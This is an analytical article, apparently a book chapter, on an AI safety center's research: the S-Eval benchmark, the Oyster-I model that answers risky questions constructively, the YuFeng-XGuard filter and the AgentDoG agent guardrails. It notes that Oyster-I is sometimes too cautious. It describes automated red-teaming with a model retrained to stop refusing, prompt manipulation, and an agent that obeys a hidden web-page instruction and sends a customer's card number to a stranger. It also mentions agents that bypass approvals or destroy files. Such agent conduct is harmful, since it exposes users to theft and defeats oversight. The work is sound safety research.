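*S-Eval* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to write test questions and another to judge the answers. Its title page names Alibaba Group and Zhejiang University but not the center. The paper is linked to the center through five of its twelve authors, including Xue Hui, who were later core contributors to a model the center released under its own name.

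The system starts from a taxonomy that divides eight broad areas, such as hate speech and data privacy, into 102 specific risks. The researchers retrained a Qwen model so that it no longer refuses to write harmful questions. In a comparison, GPT-4 refused 80% of requests to write questions about crime. The retrained model can work from the definition of a risk, from facts collected on the web, or from an older question that it rewrites more subtly. Software then removes near-duplicates and questions that several other models already answer safely. The system produced 20,000 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, plus 200,000 manipulated versions.

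The judge is another Qwen model, trained on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 labeled and specialists corrected. It returns a verdict, a score and a short explanation. On 2,000 human-labeled answers, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on safe answers) was 92.2% in Chinese and 88.2% in English. GPT-4 Turbo reached 78.0% and 72.4%, mainly because it missed many answers that the labelers considered harmful. Part of this gap may reflect different standards, since only the Qwen judge was trained to apply the researchers' definition of harm. All 2,000 answers also came from one small Qwen model.

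The 21 models tested scored much lower on S-Eval than on older tests. In Chinese, GPT-4 Turbo gave safe answers to 94.2% of the questions in AdvBench, an earlier benchmark, but to only 57.7% of those in S-Eval. Scores fell partly because the researchers had removed the easy questions, so the wide spread of scores between models is better evidence that the test was useful.

Those models are now obsolete, but the taxonomy is still in use. The center adopted a version of it for its 2026 filter. A later benchmark, SEval2.0, checks whether a judge lets safe and helpful answers through. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents S-Eval as part of a move from hand-written tests to automatic ones.

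### Guidance instead of refusal

S-Eval's judge counts a flat refusal as a safe answer. *Oyster-I*, which the center published under its own name in September 2025, starts from the harm such refusals can do. Many people who ask risky questions have no bad intentions. A worried parent may ask about an unproven remedy for a child, and a person in crisis may ask whether an overdose would be painless. A refusal helps neither of them and may send them to a less careful source. Duan and colleagues support this with psychological research on stress and help-seeking, but they did not measure how often it happens to chatbot users.

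For the question about the overdose, the researchers gave a bare refusal a score of 0. Oyster-I's answer scored 1, the maximum. It acknowledged the person's pain, corrected the belief that such a death would be painless, provided a crisis line, and advised going to a hospital.

The method treats a conversation as a leader–follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The leader moves first and plans for the follower's likely reaction. Here the model leads by choosing an answer, and the user reacts by staying, asking again or leaving. The model's payoff is:

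Π(x, y, θ) = α · Retention(θ, x, y) − β · Risk(x, y, g) − γ · Cost(y)

- x is the user's query and y is the model's answer.
- θ is the type of user: benign, sensitive or malicious. The model cannot observe it and has to infer it from the query and its context.
- Retention is the user's willingness to keep using the model, which Duan and colleagues assume rises with satisfaction.
- Risk is the harm the answer could do, judged by g, the safety guidelines that the query triggers. It includes harm to the developer, such as fines and a damaged reputation.
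- Cost is the computation needed to produce the answer.
- α, β and γ are weights.

Duan and colleagues treat the cost as constant and drop it, then set α = 1 and β = 2. A safe answer that fully satisfies the user scores 1, a refusal that satisfies nobody scores 0, and an unsafe answer that fully satisfies the user scores 1 − 2 = −1. β has to be larger than α because otherwise giving a malicious user what he wants would score at least as high as refusing.

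The formula measures the benefit to the developer, not to the user. A person in distress who keeps returning to a chatbot is not necessarily better off, and the formula cannot distinguish users who are from users who are not. The game is also simpler in practice than its name suggests, because it includes the user's reaction only as a satisfaction rating for a single answer.

To choose the guidelines g, the model classifies each query by category, severity and intent. The category is the subject, such as self-harm or commercial fraud. The severity has three levels: no risk, a possible breach of law or ethics, and a deliberate attack. The intent can be an inquiry, a harmful opinion or a malicious instruction. The model may answer a question about the effects of cyanide, which is an inquiry, but should refuse a request for help with a bomb, which is a malicious instruction.

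### One query, step by step

Before answering, the model works out in four steps what the user needs, what is risky about the request, which guidelines apply and how to respond. For harmless queries it skips the two steps about risk. While training data is being prepared, two language models with detailed instructions score each draft answer and write suggestions for improving it. The system then revises the reasoning behind the draft. Duan and colleagues call this Linguistic Backpropagation, after the algorithm that trains neural networks by passing errors backward through their layers.

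In the main example, a food manufacturer asks what to add to its products to keep customers coming back. The initial draft recommends a blend of sugar, salt and fat designed to be addictive. The safety evaluator classifies the query as a request for advice on a commercial violation and scores the draft 0. It suggests replacing the manipulation with responsible and legal product development.

The revised draft overcorrects, declining to discuss illegal strategies and telling the manufacturer to operate legally. The satisfaction evaluator then scores it −1, 0 or 1 on each of five qualities: politeness, willingness to help, task completion, logic and richness of information. The total is converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate example, a bare refusal to a student looking for a pirated copy of Photoshop scored −3 in total, or 0.2 on that scale. After the evaluator's feedback, the food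 answer recommends layered flavors, contrasting textures and openness about where ingredients come from.

Suppose the manipulative draft, the near-refusal and the final answer had satisfaction ratings of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 (invented numbers). The manipulative draft's payoff would be 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the other two payoffs would equal their ratings. The safety round may change any part of the strategy, but the satisfaction round may not change the parts that concern safety, which keeps the manipulative advice from returning.

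The quality of the result depends on the evaluators' judgment. The final answer still recommends aromas that trigger appetite and packaging that creates an emotional connection, which a stricter evaluator might also call manipulative.

The researchers applied the procedure to 33,170 samples, paired better drafts with worse ones and trained the model to prefer the better drafts. The finished model, Oyster-I, reasons through the steps and answers once, without the evaluators.

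### What Oyster-I gained and lost

Duan and colleagues wrote their own 383-query test, the Constructive Benchmark. They scored the answers with the same formula, which amounts to average satisfaction minus twice the share of unsafe answers. Each cell below gives the rating from an automatic judge, then the one from trained human annotators.

| Model | Safety | Satisfaction | Constructive Score |
|---|---|---|---|
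| Qwen3-14B (base model) | 0.919 / 0.830 | 0.635 / 0.659 | 0.475 / 0.319 |
| Oyster-I on Qwen3-14B | 0.979 / 0.950 | 0.605 / 0.600 | 0.563 / 0.500 |
| GPT-5 | 0.937 / 0.890 | 0.733 / 0.720 | 0.608 / 0.500 |

In the main result, Oyster-I had a Constructive Score of 0.5627, against 0.6075 for GPT-5, which was then OpenAI's newest model and presumably far larger. With human raters, the two tied at 0.5004, but only because the weight β was set to 2. GPT-5 satisfied users more and Oyster-I gave fewer unsafe answers, so on the human ratings GPT-5 would lead at any lower weight and Oyster-I at any higher one. Duan and colleagues chose 2 partly because it separated the models well, and they suggest a higher value for uses such as medical advice.

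Oyster-I satisfied users slightly less than its own base model did, although the project aimed to go beyond refusal. Its higher score comes entirely from giving fewer unsafe answers. Other safety training reduces satisfaction more. When the researchers applied their method to a model derived from DeepSeek, it scored 0.5527, while RealSafe, an existing safety-trained version of that model, scored 0.3333.

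The automatic judge was QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, which the researchers had also used to prepare the training data. This could have favored Oyster-I. The concern is somewhat reduced because human raters rated Oyster-I more favorably against GPT-5 than the judge did.

Oyster-I averaged 98.12 for safety on four public tests, up from 94.73 for its base model. About two-thirds of the gain came from WildChat, a test based on longer conversations. Oyster-I also resisted manipulated prompts considerably better than the base model did.

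The effect on general ability was mixed. Language understanding fell from 80.12 to 77.08, with the largest drop, nearly ten points, on common-sense questions. Overall capability, the mean of the averages for knowledge, understanding, and mathematics and code, rose from 82.75 to 84.20. But without the rise in one coding test, HumanEval, from 70.12 to 90.85, the overall figure would have fallen to about 82.5.

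The low starting score of 70.12 is also suspicious. The same base model got 92.07 on HumanEval-Plus, which checks solutions to the same problems more strictly. A model should not do better on the stricter version, so the lower score probably reflects a problem with how its answers were formatted or processed. The safest reading is that the training left general ability about the same and reduced language understanding somewhat.

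Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is only in Chinese and consists mostly of single exchanges. It also has few queries about self-harm, subtle bias or emotional distress. These are the cases that motivated the project, so the evidence is weakest where refusals may do the most damage. A single exchange cannot show whether a person in distress calmed down, sought help or asked again in different words. Duan and colleagues add that Oyster-I is sometimes too cautious and sometimes still gives usable information in response to borderline harmful queries.

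### A filter with changeable rules

*YuFeng-XGuard*, published in January 2026 under the name Alibaba-AAIG, describes a guardrail model in two sizes, 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both built on Qwen3. The model was Alibaba's second guardrail release in a few months, after the Qwen team's Qwen3Guard.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. YuFeng-XGuard's first token is a code for "safe" or for one of 28 categories of risk, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. A platform can act on the code and score immediately or let the model continue and write an explanation for a human reviewer. The platform can also set a different threshold for each category.

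Operators can change YuFeng-XGuard's rules by adding instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a shopping site bans a list of goods that includes hunting tools, and a user asks for three selling points for a mousetrap that also catches weasels. The model assigns the request to the banned-goods category with a confidence of 0.67, so the site would block it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. To train YuFeng-XGuard to follow the rules it is given, the developers had another model generate rules that either kept or reversed the usual verdict on a text.

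The model writes its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation justifies the verdict but may not be the reason for it. The developers also tried asking for the explanation first, which usually lowered accuracy in the basic version. Reinforcement learning largely fixed this, but the final model still gives its verdict first because explaining first is slower.

They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags. The larger model averaged 82.8 on ten tests of prompts, against 79.4 for PolyGuard, the best competitor. It averaged 85.7 on seven tests of answers, against 83.6 for the best version of Qwen3Guard. The small model came close, averaging 82.5 on prompts and 84.8 on answers.

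Each of these leads depends largely on one test. Most of the advantage over PolyGuard comes from a test of harmless prompts that look dangerous, where YuFeng-XGuard scored 41.9 and PolyGuard 10.3. Without that test, YuFeng-XGuard averages 87.3 and PolyGuard 87.1. S-Eval is also one of the tests of answers, although its data and taxonomy were a foundation of YuFeng-XGuard's training. Without S-Eval, Qwen3Guard's more lenient setting averages 85.9 and YuFeng-XGuard 84.9. YuFeng-XGuard is therefore better at allowing harmless requests, but there is little evidence that it is generally better at detecting harm.

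It followed new e-commerce rules well, with an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. It did worse when the scope of an existing category changed, with an F1 of 0.75, and about a third of the texts it flagged did not break the changed rule.

### What carried over from content-risk detection

YuFeng-XGuard is the release closest to the center's original business. Like Green Net, it assigns content to a risk category and leaves the decision to the platform. The weasel trap is also an item that could appear in a Taobao listing. S-Eval drew on the same experience, since the experts who wrote its sample questions had worked in content review for years.

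Oyster-I was the larger departure, because it writes answers instead of filtering them. Its aim of satisfying the user had no obvious counterpart in the older work, because a platform does not need to satisfy a seller whose counterfeit listing it removes. The written explanations and plain-language rules were also new, as the older counterfeit detector produced a single risk score.

It is unclear whether Alibaba's products use any of this. According to Yuan and colleagues, an unnamed "industrial partner" used S-Eval to test several models that served millions of people. The partner is probably Alibaba, since it employs several of the paper's authors. Neither *Oyster-I* nor *YuFeng-XGuard* names an Alibaba product that runs its model. The center released both models publicly, so other companies may be using them.

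### Toward agents

Duan and colleagues planned to extend their approach to AI agents, and some of the center's staff have since worked on agent safety with others. *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail model that reviews everything an agent does during a task. Its title page credits only the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but its authors include Hui Xue, Jialing Tao and Zhikai Chen, whose names also appear in the center's own reports. The center probably had some part in the work, but AgentDoG is not one of its releases.

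A filter that reads only an agent's final message can miss a dangerous step the agent took earlier. Suppose an agent booking a hotel reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send the customer's card number to a stranger. It obeys, completes the booking and reports success. AgentDoG checks each action and identifies the source of the risk (the web page), the failure (an action the customer never approved) and the harm (lost privacy and perhaps money). Oyster-I also grades risk in three ways, but its categories describe a user's question rather than how an agent's action went wrong.

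*AgentDoG 1.5* followed in May 2026, again under the Shanghai laboratory's name. It also covers risks specific to agents that write software or work across several sessions, such as making destructive changes to a user's files or bypassing a required approval. Its smallest version has 0.8 billion parameters, and its developers trained the models on only about 1,000 examples. The center's part in this version, if any, is unconfirmed.
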